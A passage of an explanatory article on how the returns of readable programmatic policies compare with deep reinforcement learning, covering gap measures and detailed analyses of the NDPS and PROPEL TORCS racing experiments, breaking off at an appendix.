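# How the Returns of Programmatic Policies Compare with Those of Deep Reinforcement Learning

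## Programs, neural networks and how their returns are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, while a smaller line of research uses short programs that a person can read. Both kinds of policy can attempt the same task, and researchers have compared their scores in TORCS (a car-racing simulator), Karel (a grid world with a marker-collecting robot), MuJoCo (a physics simulator for walking machines and other bodies), Atari video games and microRTS (a small real-time strategy game).

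### Episodes and returns

One run of a task from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over it, so an episode with rewards of 1, 0 and 5 has a return of 6. Many definitions give later rewards less weight. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

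return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the undiscounted sum of rewards. Either measure allows a fair comparison if it applies to both policies, though an algorithm may well train on the discounted return while the results table gives the undiscounted total. Starting positions and chance events vary between episodes, so a score is normally an average over several of them.

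The objective is the same for both representations. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for the policy with the highest expected return within a class of policies. The class consists of every setting of the weights in a given network for neural policies, and every program that a given language allows for programmatic policies.

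### One policy, written two ways

CartPole is a standard beginner's task: a pole stands hinged on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give a program that reaches the task's maximum score of 500. With names in place of their symbols, it looks like this:

```
def policy(position, velocity, angle, angular_velocity):
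    total = (-0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
             - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity)
    if total > 0:
        return "left"
    else:
        return "right"
```

Suppose the cart is stationary at the centre and the pole leans right by 0.1 radians. The total is −0.82, so the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole. If the pole leans left by the same amount, the total is 0.5 and the program pushes the cart left.

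A neural policy for CartPole takes the same four numbers as input. Its first layer computes many weighted sums of them and passes each through a smooth curve. A second layer does the same with the results, and the output layer produces a probability for each push. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used two hidden layers of 64 units for simulated robots. A network of that shape with CartPole's four inputs and two outputs would have 4,610 adjustable numbers, compared with five in the program. But a network with one unit, using the program's five numbers and a threshold at zero, would make exactly the same choices as the program. On a task this simple, the choice of representation alone need not lower the return. On harder tasks, returns depend more on which behaviours each class of policy can represent and on how well the training method finds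 the good ones.

A domain-specific language defines the class of programmatic policies. In the language that Hu and colleagues use, a program is either a single action or a chain of if-then-else branches, each with a weighted sum of the observations as its condition. Other languages add loops, memory of earlier observations or ready-made controllers. People can narrow the choice further with a sketch, which is a partly written program or restricted grammar whose blanks the search fills in. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding the program with the highest return on a given task among those a given sketch permits. A good sketch makes the search much easier, and the program's score then partly reflects human knowledge of the task.

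### How the networks learn

Small changes to a network's weights make small changes to its behaviour, so an algorithm can estimate which direction of change raises the return and adjust the weights that way. Many of the neural baselines use one of two such algorithms. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, runs the current policy for a batch of steps and then makes several passes of updates over that batch. It clips the objective so that there is no further benefit to moving an action's probability far from its old value (beyond 20%, in the setting that did best in Schulman and colleagues' tests). DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, handles continuous actions such as a steering angle. One network outputs the action, and a second estimates the return that will follow. Using a store of past steps, the algorithm trains both networks, adjusting the first to raise the second's estimate.

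Programs rarely offer such a slope. Replacing a branch with a loop is a jump, and the return may jump with it.

### Three routes to a program

Distillation avoids the problem by first training a network, called the neural oracle, and then searching for a program whose actions match the oracle's. Verma, Murali and colleagues argue that distance from the oracle is a simpler target than return, which adds up rewards over a long period and can vary irregularly from one program to the next.

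Copying has a difficulty of its own, however. A program that has studied only the situations its teacher meets will sooner or later make a mistake, land in a situation that the teacher never visited, and have no example to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a figure on the damage. If the copy errs with probability ε in the teacher's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over an episode of T steps. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, where the error rate by itself would suggest a tenth of one. Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. With a program as the learner, it has four steps:

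1. Run the teacher and record each situation it meets, together with the action it takes there.
2. Fit a program to these pairs.
3. Run the program, and ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the program reaches.
4. Add the answers to the earlier pairs, fit a new program to the whole collection, and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the program that does best on validation. A neural teacher suits this procedure because it can be queried as often as the search requires. Ross and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in return now grows in proportion to the length of the episode instead of its square, provided the teacher could recover from any single mistake with little loss of return. But the bound also includes the error of the program that best imitates the teacher. If no program in the language can match the teacher closely,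 further rounds will not remove that error. Plain DAgger also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the wrong action loses a point at once or makes no difference, so close agreement with the teacher does not guarantee a similar return.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss from this process the distillation gap. To reduce it, they alternate between improving a mixture of program and network by gradient steps and fitting a new program to that mixture. Each round starts from the latest program, so the mixture, which serves as the teacher, stays close to what the programming language can express.

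The second approach uses no teacher and searches the language directly for programs with high return. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. The search starts with a random program, makes variants by replacing a piece of it with randomly generated code, and runs each variant to measure its return. If a variant scores higher, the search repeats from that variant; otherwise it stops. Hill climbing can therefore stop at a mediocre program whose variants are all worse. Hu and colleagues also criticise local search for using only the score from each trial and discarding the step-by-step record.

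Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, make this kind of search differentiable. They give every choice in the grammar a weight, run the weighted blend of all programs up to a certain depth as one policy, and train the weights and the programs' constants by policy gradient. They then keep the most likely program and train its constants again. Hu and colleagues found that this selection can discard branches the return depended on, and that more training does not always recover the lost return. Their method pushes the blend towards a single program during training.

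The third and newest route is to have a language model write the code. In Ahmed and colleagues' version for games, the model writes a Python function from a description of the observations and actions. The function plays an episode, and the model receives the record of play with the return and writes a revision. Revisions are often worse, so the system keeps the best program so far. For walking robots, the model writes formulas that compute useful quantities from the observation and the time, and a numerical search sets the weights that turn those quantities into joint torques. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) also separates structure from numbers. The model mixes two earlier programs, alters one or writes a new one, and an optimiser tunes the constants for total reward over 1,000 steps. Such systems can need few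 environment steps, but that count excludes anything the model had already learned about a game from its training text.

### Three measures of the gap

Let N be the neural policy's score and P the program's score on the same task. The return gap is N − P, which is negative when the program scores higher. The gap is in the task's own units, so a gap of 50 may be trivial in one game and large in another. Dividing it by the neural score gives the relative gap, (N − P)/N, a percentage that looks comparable across tasks.

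The relative gap in return is often an unreliable measure of how much worse a program performs than a neural policy. If the program scores 90 and the neural policy 100 on a hypothetical task, the gap is 10%. Adding a bonus of 900 to every episode, whatever the agent does, reduces the gap to 1% without changing how either policy behaves.

| | Original rewards | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 20 | 920 |
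| Program | 90 | 990 |
| Neural policy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 10 |
| Relative gap | 10% | 1% |
| Program's normalised score | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The last row gives the program's normalised score, (P − R)/(N − R), which is its improvement over the random policy's score R as a share of the neural policy's improvement. The bonus cancels out in both differences. The normalised gap is 100% minus this score, here 12.5%. The relative gap is even less reliable when scores are negative. If the neural policy scores −100 and the program scores −110, the relative gap is −10%, which wrongly implies that the program did better.

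Normalised scores are common in reinforcement learning, but the upper reference varies. Lillicrap and colleagues set a random policy at 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator at 1. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, uses an expert policy as the upper reference, and *ANO* (2026) uses human scores for Atari and a trained neural policy for MuJoCo. A program's score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the upper reference. If that reference is the neural policy the program is being compared with, the score directly measures the gap between them.

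The effect of subtracting a random policy's score depends on the task. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists random-policy scores of about 120 on the MuJoCo task Humanoid and −289 on HalfCheetah, against top reference scores of 5,165 and 10,574. Subtracting these baselines changes the comparison little when the neural policy is strong, but a great deal when the network has barely learned. If the random policy scores 20, the network 25 and the program 30, the program's normalised score is 200%, which reflects the network's weakness more than the program's quality. Normalising also doesn't cancel a bonus for each step the agent survives, because policies that fall early collect less of it.

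### What an observed gap is made of

Even a well-chosen measure leaves open why the scores differ. Part of the difference may be a representation gap: no program in the language can behave as the best neural policy does, and return is lost for that reason. Part may be a search gap: the language contains a better program than the one the search found. The neural policy in the comparison may also fall short of the best one its network could hold, and this pulls the other way. If both sides face the same task under the same conditions, then

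observed gap = representation gap + search gap − shortfall of the neural training.

Suppose the best possible network would score 110 but the trained one scores 100, and the best program in the language would score 105 but the search finds one that scores 90. The observed gap of 10 is the 5-point difference between the best network and the best program, plus the 15 points lost in the program search, minus the 10 points lost to incomplete neural training. Tuning the network better would widen the observed gap, and a better program search would narrow it, without changing either representation.

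The sum also helps in interpreting results where the program gets the higher return. A large enough network with the same inputs and memory can usually approximate whatever a program does, so the representation gap should seldom fall much below zero, and the search gap cannot be negative. When a program does better on the training task, the first explanations to consider are therefore incomplete neural training and unequal conditions, unless the program can keep a memory or use a data structure that the network lacks.

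Experiments cannot directly measure the best possible scores, so the evidence for each part is indirect. Carvalho and colleagues hold the language fixed and change the search, which can expose a search gap. A hand-written program can also expose one if it beats the program that the search found in the same language. Evidence for a representation gap is harder to get, because failing to find a good program does not show that none exists. The literature also does not always separate the two gaps clearly. Qiu and Zhu attribute the shortfall of imitating programs to the difference between the two policy spaces, and Rajabpour and colleagues use "representation gap" for a program's inability to represent its teacher's policy. But a program that cannot copy its teacher may still earn the same return by acting differently.

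The remaining differences come from the experiment. The program may read a handful of named quantities while the network receives a full image, or the network may get ten times the environment steps and no tuning. One side may report its best run while the other reports an average over seeds, which are independent training runs. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons on unfamiliar tasks left two such variables uncontrolled, the observations and the reward function. A distilled program's teacher is often also the baseline, so a poorly trained teacher can lower both scores and make the gap look small. Some studies run no matched comparison. *EliteTable* (2026), which improves policies by editing their source code, is one of these, so it leaves open the relative strengths of program search and neural training. The size of the gap in each of the five domains therefore has to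 be interpreted in light of differences in representation, search and experiment.

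## TORCS racing in 2018: a program that imitates one neural driver

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a car in TORCS, searched for a program that imitated it, and raced them on the network's two training tracks. The network was faster on both tracks. The size of its lead depends on the measure. On one track, the program's reward was about 3% lower, but its laps took 13% longer.

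### The driving task

In its full form, TORCS provides up to 89 sensor readings, and the driver controls acceleration, brake, clutch, gear and steering. Verma and colleagues used the simpler practice mode, in which one car drives alone and does not need to plan pit stops. Their drivers received 29 readings and set two values at each step, one for acceleration and one for steering.

*Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), a manual for a competition held in the simulator, defines the available sensors. TrackPos is the car's position across the road, from −1 at the right edge to +1 at the left edge, with 0 on the centre line. Other sensors measure the engine speed, the angle between the car and the road, and the distance to the edge of the track in 19 directions, up to 200 metres. The simulator updates every 20 milliseconds, so a one-minute lap has about 3,000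 updates.

The aim is a fast lap, but a lap time arrives only once per lap, which is too rarely to guide learning. The drivers therefore receive a substitute reward at every step. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula, which also appears in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019):

reward = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |TrackPos|

Here V is the car's speed and θ is its angle to the road. The first term is speed along the road, the second penalises sideways movement, and the third penalises distance from the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues write the second term with an absolute value, so it penalises a car pointing left as much as one pointing right.

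A car doing 100 km/h straight down the centre line earns 100 per step. A car doing 120 km/h at an angle of 5 degrees, a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge, earns less despite its higher speed, about 97 (119.5 − 10.5 − 12).

### PID controllers and the sketch

The programs are built from PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds together. Cruise control in a car is a convenient example. The proportional term responds to the current error, such as being 5 km/h below the target speed. The integral term adds up recent errors, so it keeps pushing if the car stays slightly too slow on a long hill. The derivative term responds to change, easing off the accelerator when the car is already gaining speed. In the version for TORCS,

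output = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of the last five errors) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

where an error is the target minus a reading, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the strength of each term.

The sketch allows a program to be one such controller, or an if-then-else that chooses between controllers. A condition tests whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero, and a program can join conditions with "and" or "or". The search chooses the sensors, constants and conditions, with at most five nested branches. People decide before the search starts that good driving consists of switching between PID controllers.

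### The published driver

Aalborg is the harder of the two training tracks. With plainer names, the acceleration program that the search found there looks like this:

```
def acceleration(rpm, track_pos):    # the last five readings of each
    if -0.001 < track_pos[-1] < 0.001:
        target = 0.44
    else:
        target = 0.40
    errors = [target - r for r in rpm]
    return (3.97 * errors[-1]
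            + 0.01 * sum(errors)
            + 48.79 * (rpm[-2] - rpm[-1]))
```

The program tries to hold the engine at a target speed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is slightly higher when the car is on the centre line. TORCS's *Tracks*, the simulator's catalogue of circuits, lists Aalborg as 10 metres wide, so the car counts as on the centre line only when it is within 5 millimetres of it. The target is therefore 0.40 for nearly all of a lap.

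Suppose the engine reading has been steady at 0.38. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02 and the other two terms add almost nothing, so the output is 0.08, which is light throttle on a pedal that runs from 0 to 1. If the reading has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the derivative term contributes −0.49 and the total is −0.41, which the simulator clips to 0, so the car gets no throttle. If the reading has just fallen from 0.39 to 0.38, the output is 0.57. The derivative term dominates, and a change of about 0.02 between readings is enough to move the pedal across its whole range.

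The program steers on Aalborg with a single controller that has no branches. The controller reads TrackPos, has a target of 0 and uses the constants 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. When the car is left of centre, the output is negative and the car steers right.

Together the two formulas use 2 of the 29 readings, and neither reading gives information about the road ahead. The program aims for the same engine speed on a straight as in a bend, so the target has to be low enough for the sharpest corners. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the search produced a target of 0.60 for nearly the whole lap. The neural driver receives all 29 readings and has three layers of 600 units, plus some smaller ones.

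### Neurally directed program search

Verma and colleagues call their method neurally directed program search (NDPS). The method works on one track at a time and starts with a neural oracle, which they trained with DDPG on the reward above.

1. The oracle drives a lap. NDPS records the sensor readings at each step together with the oracle's action.
2. NDPS builds a pool of starting programs. It generates templates, which are programs with blanks in place of their constants, by applying the sketch's grammar rules at random and picking sensors at random, with a preference for short programs. It fits the constants so that each program's actions match the recorded ones, races the closest imitators, and keeps the one with the highest reward.
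3. The current program drives a lap. NDPS asks the oracle what it would have done at each point on that lap and adds the answers to the record.
4. NDPS generates neighbours of the current program by deleting some of its parts and regrowing them from the grammar, shorter versions first.
5. It fits each neighbour's constants to the enlarged record and selects the neighbour whose actions are closest to the oracle's.
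6. The selected program drives a lap. If its reward is higher than the previous program's, NDPS returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous program.

NDPS measures closeness by summing the distance between the program's action and the oracle's over all recorded situations. To fit the constants, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next setting. This suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

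Step 3 follows the same idea as dataset aggregation, but NDPS also uses reward to select the starting program and decide when to stop. In between, it searches for programs that imitate the oracle, so it will usually choose a closer copy over a neighbouring program that drives well in a different style. The oracle never changes, a limitation that Verma, Le and colleagues addressed a year later.

The stopping rule makes NDPS a form of hill climbing. Verma and colleagues found the result quite sensitive to the starting program, so step 2 races several candidates before choosing one.

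### Results on the training tracks

Each driver completed a three-lap race. The lap times below are averages over the race, and the rewards are averages per time step. The four middle rows show versions of NDPS, each with one component removed.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1: lap (s) | CG-Speedway-1: reward | Aalborg: lap (s) | Aalborg: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 54.27 | 118.39 | 109.66 | 71.23 |
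| No oracle | 127.09 | 58.72 | timeout | – |
| No added situations | timeout | – | timeout | – |
| No sketch | timeout | – | timeout | – |
| No branches | 61.60 | 115.25 | 165.13 | 52.81 |
| Full NDPS | 61.56 | 115.32 | 158.87 | 54.91 |

The program is slower and earns less reward than its teacher on both tracks, but the two measures give very different impressions of how much worse it is:

| Program compared with neural oracle | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
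|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 3.07 (2.6%) | 16.32 (22.9%) |
| Extra lap time | 7.29 s (13.4%) | 49.21 s (44.9%) |
| Average speed, oracle | 137 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Average speed, program | 120 km/h | 59 km/h |
| Loss of average speed | 11.8% | 31.0% |

Each speed is the track's length divided by the lap time. TORCS's catalogue gives the lengths as 2.06 km for CG-Speedway-1 (listed as G Track 1) and 2.59 km for Aalborg.

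Most of the disagreement comes from the penalties in the reward. On CG-Speedway-1 the oracle averages 137 km/h but earns only 118 per step, so it loses about 18 to sideways movement and distance from the centre. The program loses only about 5, so its reward is only 3 lower even though it drives 16 km/h slower. On Aalborg the penalties are about 14 for the oracle and 4 for the program. These figures are approximate, but they fit the slow program found without an oracle, which averages 58 km/h and earns 58.72.

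The rest arises because lap time is distance divided by speed, so a percentage loss of speed always produces a larger percentage increase in time. The effect is small on CG-Speedway-1, where 11.8% less speed means 13.4% more time, but larger on Aalborg, where 31% less speed means 45% more time.

The comparison also depends on averaging the reward per step, because a slower lap has more steps and each normally earns some reward. Multiplying the averages by the lap times gives the program a total reward per lap about 10% higher than the oracle's on CG-Speedway-1 and 12% higher on Aalborg. If each lap were an episode, the return gap would be negative on both tracks, even though the program is much slower. Speed along the road, added up over a lap, comes to roughly the length of the track for every driver, so only the penalties separate the totals. Lap time is the better measure for a race, and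 by that measure the gap is substantial on both tracks.

The oracle's penalties also raise doubts about how well it was trained. Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each driver's steering over a race. Steering runs from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left), so the standard deviation can be at most 1, which would require the wheel to spend half the time at each extreme. On Aalborg it was 0.90 for the oracle and 0.25 for the program, and on CG-Speedway-1 it was 0.60 and 0.13. A network that swings the wheel from side to side for much of a lap is probably some way from the best driver its weights could encode. A better-trained network might well have widened the gap.

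It is also unclear how typical this oracle was. Lillicrap and colleagues, who introduced DDPG, trained it on TORCS five times from sensor readings. Some runs learned to complete a circuit and others failed; the average score was −393 and the best was 1,840. Rajabpour and colleagues describe the 2018 results as covering three models, but the table gives a single figure for each driver and track, with no spread. A 7-second difference could depend on which network served as the teacher, but the 49-second difference on Aalborg is harder to attribute to chance.

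The smoother program did outperform the network in some other tests. It completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed, and it handled faulty sensors better. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and TrackPos readings half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976, even though the program uses only those two sensors.

### What the search needed

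The versions that lack a component help separate the effect of the search from the effect of the language. A timeout means only that twelve hours of search found no program that could finish the race.

Without the oracle, the search found a program for CG-Speedway-1 that took 127 seconds per lap, more than twice as long as the full method's program. The same language could express the faster program, so at least 65 seconds of that lap time is due to the search rather than the language. On Aalborg, the search without an oracle found no program that could finish. Because the full method gets its better results by imitating a neural network, its scores depend on first training a competent one.

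Removing step 3, which left only the oracle's own laps in the record, led to timeouts on both tracks. Dataset aggregation was designed to fix this weakness of plain copying.

The version without a sketch searched the full policy language and also failed on both tracks. That language includes every program the sketch allows, including the one that laps CG-Speedway-1 in 61.56 seconds, so this version failed only because its search didn't find a good program. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the human-written sketch helps.

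Removing the branches did far less damage. With one PID controller per action, the program was 0.04 seconds slower on CG-Speedway-1 and 6.26 seconds slower on Aalborg. Even on Aalborg, branching closed only about a ninth of the time gap between the branch-free program and the oracle. Most of the driving ability evidently comes from the PID formula and its fitted constants.

When two programs lap within one second of each other, NDPS returns the one with fewer branches, because different starting positions can change a lap time by that much. This rule can add at most about a second to the lap time, a small part of the gap on either track. The published acceleration program for CG-Speedway-1 contains a branch even though the branch-free version was only 0.04 seconds slower, probably because the two came from separate searches. The branch's condition holds only within a millimetre of the centre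 line, so it can hardly affect the lap time.

It is less certain how much of the remaining gap is due to the language. The published driver can't slow down for a bend before reaching it, which looks like a serious handicap on a twisting track. But the sketch allows conditions on any of the 29 sensors. The network learned to drive from these sensors, so they probably include the distance readings. If they do, a program could use a high engine target when the road ahead is clear and a low one when it isn't. NDPS did not find such a program, so some of the 49 seconds on Aalborg may also be due to the search. However, nobody tested a hand-written program of this kind in the experiment.

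### Classic control tasks

Verma and colleagues also ran NDPS on three small tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm above a given height. In CartPole, it balances a pole, with a maximum score of 200. In MountainCar, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth to climb a hill. The oracle was a dueling double deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action and suits tasks with only two or three actions. Higher scores are better in all three tasks.

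| | Acrobot | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | −63.17 | 197.53 | −84.73 |
| NDPS, constants fitted by a logic solver | −84.16 | 183.15 | −108.06 |
| NDPS, constants fitted by Bayesian optimisation | −127.21 | 143.21 | −143.86 |
| Score that counts as solved | none | 195 | −110 |
| Minimum score | −200 | 8 | −200 |

The neural policy has the highest return on all three. With the logic solver, the program passes the threshold for MountainCar but not the one for CartPole. The solver treats each of the oracle's recorded actions as a constraint on the constants and satisfies as many as it can. It works well with a few discrete actions but does not scale to continuous steering and acceleration, so the TORCS experiments used only Bayesian optimisation.

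The two NDPS rows differ only in how the method fits the constants, yet their scores differ by 40 points on CartPole and by more than 35 on each of the other two tasks. On all three, this difference is larger than the remaining gap between the better program and the oracle. CartPole's remaining 14-point gap is probably not due to a limit of the policy language either, because the language can express the weighted-sum program shown earlier, which scored 500 on a longer version of the task. The program NDPS returned uses only two of the four readings.

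## TORCS racing in 2019: twenty-five seeds, crashes and a hand-written starting program

NDPS searched for programs that imitated a network whose weights never changed. In 2019, Verma and colleagues replaced this fixed teacher with one that changes after every new program. They compared their method, PROPEL (imitation-projected programmatic reinforcement learning), with DDPG on five TORCS tracks, using 25 seeds. On the three tracks where most of the networks learned to drive, short PID programs were slower than the networks, while decision trees were close to the networks in speed and beat them on one track. On the other two tracks, DDPG crashed for most seeds, and both kinds of program beat it. That last result is due in large part to a slow hand-written controller, which PROPEL started from and DDPG did not.

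### How PROPEL works

PROPEL starts from a program and repeats two steps:

1. It holds the program fixed and adds a neural correction. The car's action becomes the program's output plus w times the network's output, where w is a small weight. The network starts each round from random values, and DDPG trains it to raise the return of the sum.
2. It treats the sum as a teacher and searches for a program that imitates it, using dataset aggregation. This program replaces the old one.

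Suppose the program sets the throttle to 0.3 on a straight, the network outputs 1 and w is 0.2. The car then gets a throttle of 0.5. If going faster there raises the return, training keeps the correction, and the search looks for a program that also outputs about 0.5, perhaps one with a higher target engine speed.

PROPEL therefore never needs a program's gradient. Because the correction is small, the sum of the program and the correction should also be easier to imitate than a network that learned to drive on its own.

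Verma and colleagues tried both the PID program of the 2018 experiment, in a slightly simplified language, and a regression tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the sensor readings and stores an action at the end of each path. Two simpler methods imitate a trained DDPG network and then stop. NDPS produces PID programs this way, and VIPER, a distillation method from 2018, produces trees.

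### The regret bound and its convexity assumption

PROPEL comes with a mathematical guarantee about its regret, which is how much worse its programs perform, averaged over the rounds, than the best program in the language. The proof measures performance as a cost, so lower is better. Up to a constant factor,

average cost over T rounds − cost of the best program ≤ σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here σ is the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their systematic error, and ε is the distance between each new program and the best available imitation of the teacher. With perfect imitation and no systematic error, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Otherwise, the errors keep the bound above a fixed level however long PROPEL runs. For example, if ε is 0.01, the first term never falls below 0.1σ. The main attraction of the result is that the errors do not build up from one round to the next.

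The proof assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that a policy that averages the actions of two others never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving can easily break this assumption. If a post stands in the middle of a road, one driver can pass it on the left and another on the right, but a driver who averages their steering hits it. When the cost is convex, a policy that no small change can improve is also the best one. Without convexity, PROPEL can get stuck at a mediocre program even though the language contains a much better one. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the search gap in TORCS is small.

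The set of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues note that random mixtures of programs would satisfy this condition, but PROPEL returns only the program from the last round. In the worst case, the noise σ can also grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and a lap of TORCS takes thousands of steps. Even if every assumption holds, the bound compares PROPEL with the best program, so it gives no information about the representation gap.

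### Results on five tracks

DDPG trained for 600 episodes on each track, using a standard open-source implementation whose settings others had already tuned. PPO and TRPO, an older relative of PPO, did not learn to complete the tracks, so DDPG is the only neural baseline. The drivers now controlled the brake as well as the steering and acceleration. Each trained policy drove a three-lap race, and its score was the time of its fastest lap.

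The table gives the median lap time in seconds over the 25 seeds, counting a crash as an infinite time. The number of seeds that crashed is in brackets. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds crashed.

| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0) | 322.59 (0) | 244.19 (0) | 340.29 (0) | 402.89 (0) |
| DDPG | 78.82 (6) | 89.71 (7) | 101.06 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
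| NDPS (PID programs) | 108.25 (6) | 126.80 (7) | 163.25 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
| VIPER (trees) | 83.60 (6) | 87.53 (7) | 110.57 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
| PROPEL with PID programs | 93.67 (1) | 119.17 (1) | 147.28 (3) | 124.58 (4) | 256.59 (4) |
| PROPEL with trees | 78.33 (1) | 79.39 (1) | 109.83 (4) | 118.80 (6) | 236.01 (9) |

Subtracting DDPG's median from each of the others gives the gap in seconds on the first three tracks. A positive gap means the program is slower than the network.

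| Lap time minus DDPG's | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS | +29.43 | +37.09 | +62.19 |
| PROPEL with PID programs | +14.85 | +29.46 | +46.22 |
| VIPER | +4.78 | −2.18 | +9.51 |
| PROPEL with trees | −0.49 | −10.32 | +8.77 |

PROPEL's PID programs take 19% longer than the network on G-Track, 33% longer on E-Road and 46% longer on Aalborg. Its trees match the network on G-Track, but are 12% faster on E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg.

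The reversal on E-Road is probably smaller than it looks. The median of 25 runs is the 13th fastest. Only 18 of DDPG's networks finished, so its median is one of its slower finishing times, while 24 of PROPEL's trees finished, which puts their median near the middle of the finishers. VIPER has as many failures as DDPG and is still 2 seconds faster, so a tree seems able to match the network on this track.

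NDPS and VIPER both imitate DDPG networks and have the same number of failures, but VIPER's trees are 25 seconds faster than NDPS's programs on G-Track, 39 on E-Road and 53 on Aalborg. The quality of the teachers can't easily explain differences of that size. One likely cause is the policy language, because a tree can base every decision on any of the sensors, whereas the acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print for PROPEL reads only engine speed and TrackPos, like the one from 2018. It switches between target engine speeds of 0.45 and 0.39, depending on whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line. Search may matter too, since fitting a tree to recorded actions is a routine calculation, while NDPS has to look for a good PID program among variants of its current one and fit the constants of each.

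Comparing PROPEL with NDPS points more directly to a search gap. Both produce PID programs, but PROPEL's are 15 seconds faster on G-Track, 8 on E-Road and 16 on Aalborg. Some of the difference arises because PROPEL's programs crash less often, which shifts the median towards faster runs. The rest arises because NDPS didn't find faster programs that its language could express.

These lap times are not comparable with those from 2018, which were averages over a race's three laps rather than the best of the three. The tracks also differ, despite their similar names. The 2019 G-Track is 3,186 metres long, which matches G Track 2 (3.19 km) in the TORCS catalogue, while the 2018 CG-Speedway-1 is the 2.06 km G Track 1. Treating them as the same track would make NDPS appear 47 seconds slower in 2019 than in 2018.

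On Aalborg, a track used in both experiments, the NDPS program averaged 158.87 seconds a lap in 2018, and the median best lap in 2019 was 163.25 seconds. A best lap can't be slower than the average of the same race, so the 2019 programs were slower than the one published in 2018 by somewhat more than these figures suggest. The 2018 program may have had an unusually good teacher, or the search may have been lucky. The twenty-five seeds in 2019 give a better idea of what the method usually produces.

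### How distilled programs inherit failed runs

On each of the five tracks, DDPG, NDPS and VIPER crashed in the same number of the 25 runs. The counts by track were 6, 7, 10, 17 and 23, which give crash ratios of 0.24, 0.28, 0.40, 0.68 and 0.92.

Each distilled program probably succeeded or failed along with its own teacher network. If a network never learned to get round Ruudskogen, its recorded laps end in crashes. Dataset aggregation does not help, because it uses the same network to choose the correct actions for the new situations that the program reaches, and the network's choices there are poor too. The search can therefore imitate the network perfectly and still return a program that crashes.

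No track has more failed programs than failed networks either, so the counts match exactly. Imitation apparently made laps slower but never stopped a program from finishing. The experimenters may also have recorded a failure whenever the teacher failed, without running the program search. In either case, the 17 NDPS crashes on Ruudskogen are evidence about DDPG and show almost nothing about what PID programs can do. PROPEL's results confirm this, since 21 of its 25 PID programs completed the track.

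DDPG was also unreliable in a later TORCS experiment. Rajabpour and colleagues trained it with a reward that gives half as much credit for speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G Track 1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg.

### The advantage of a hand-written start

The PROPEL runs in the table started from a hand-written PID controller. It was slow, averaging 34 to 38 km/h on every track (track length divided by lap time), compared with about 146 km/h for DDPG on G-Track. But it never crashed, and because it finished on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, its median there was better than DDPG's even before any learning.

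PROPEL improved considerably on the hand-written starting program. Its PID programs average about 95 km/h on Ruudskogen and 53 km/h on Alpine-2, and its trees are slightly faster on both. The extra speed made them somewhat less reliable, and 4 of the 25 PID programs and 9 of the 25 trees crashed on Alpine-2. PROPEL did learn, but it only had to make a safe driver faster, whereas DDPG first had to learn to stay on the road.

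In an appendix, Verma and colleagues take this advantage away. They start PROPEL from a program distilled from a DDPG network and leave the rest of the method as it was:

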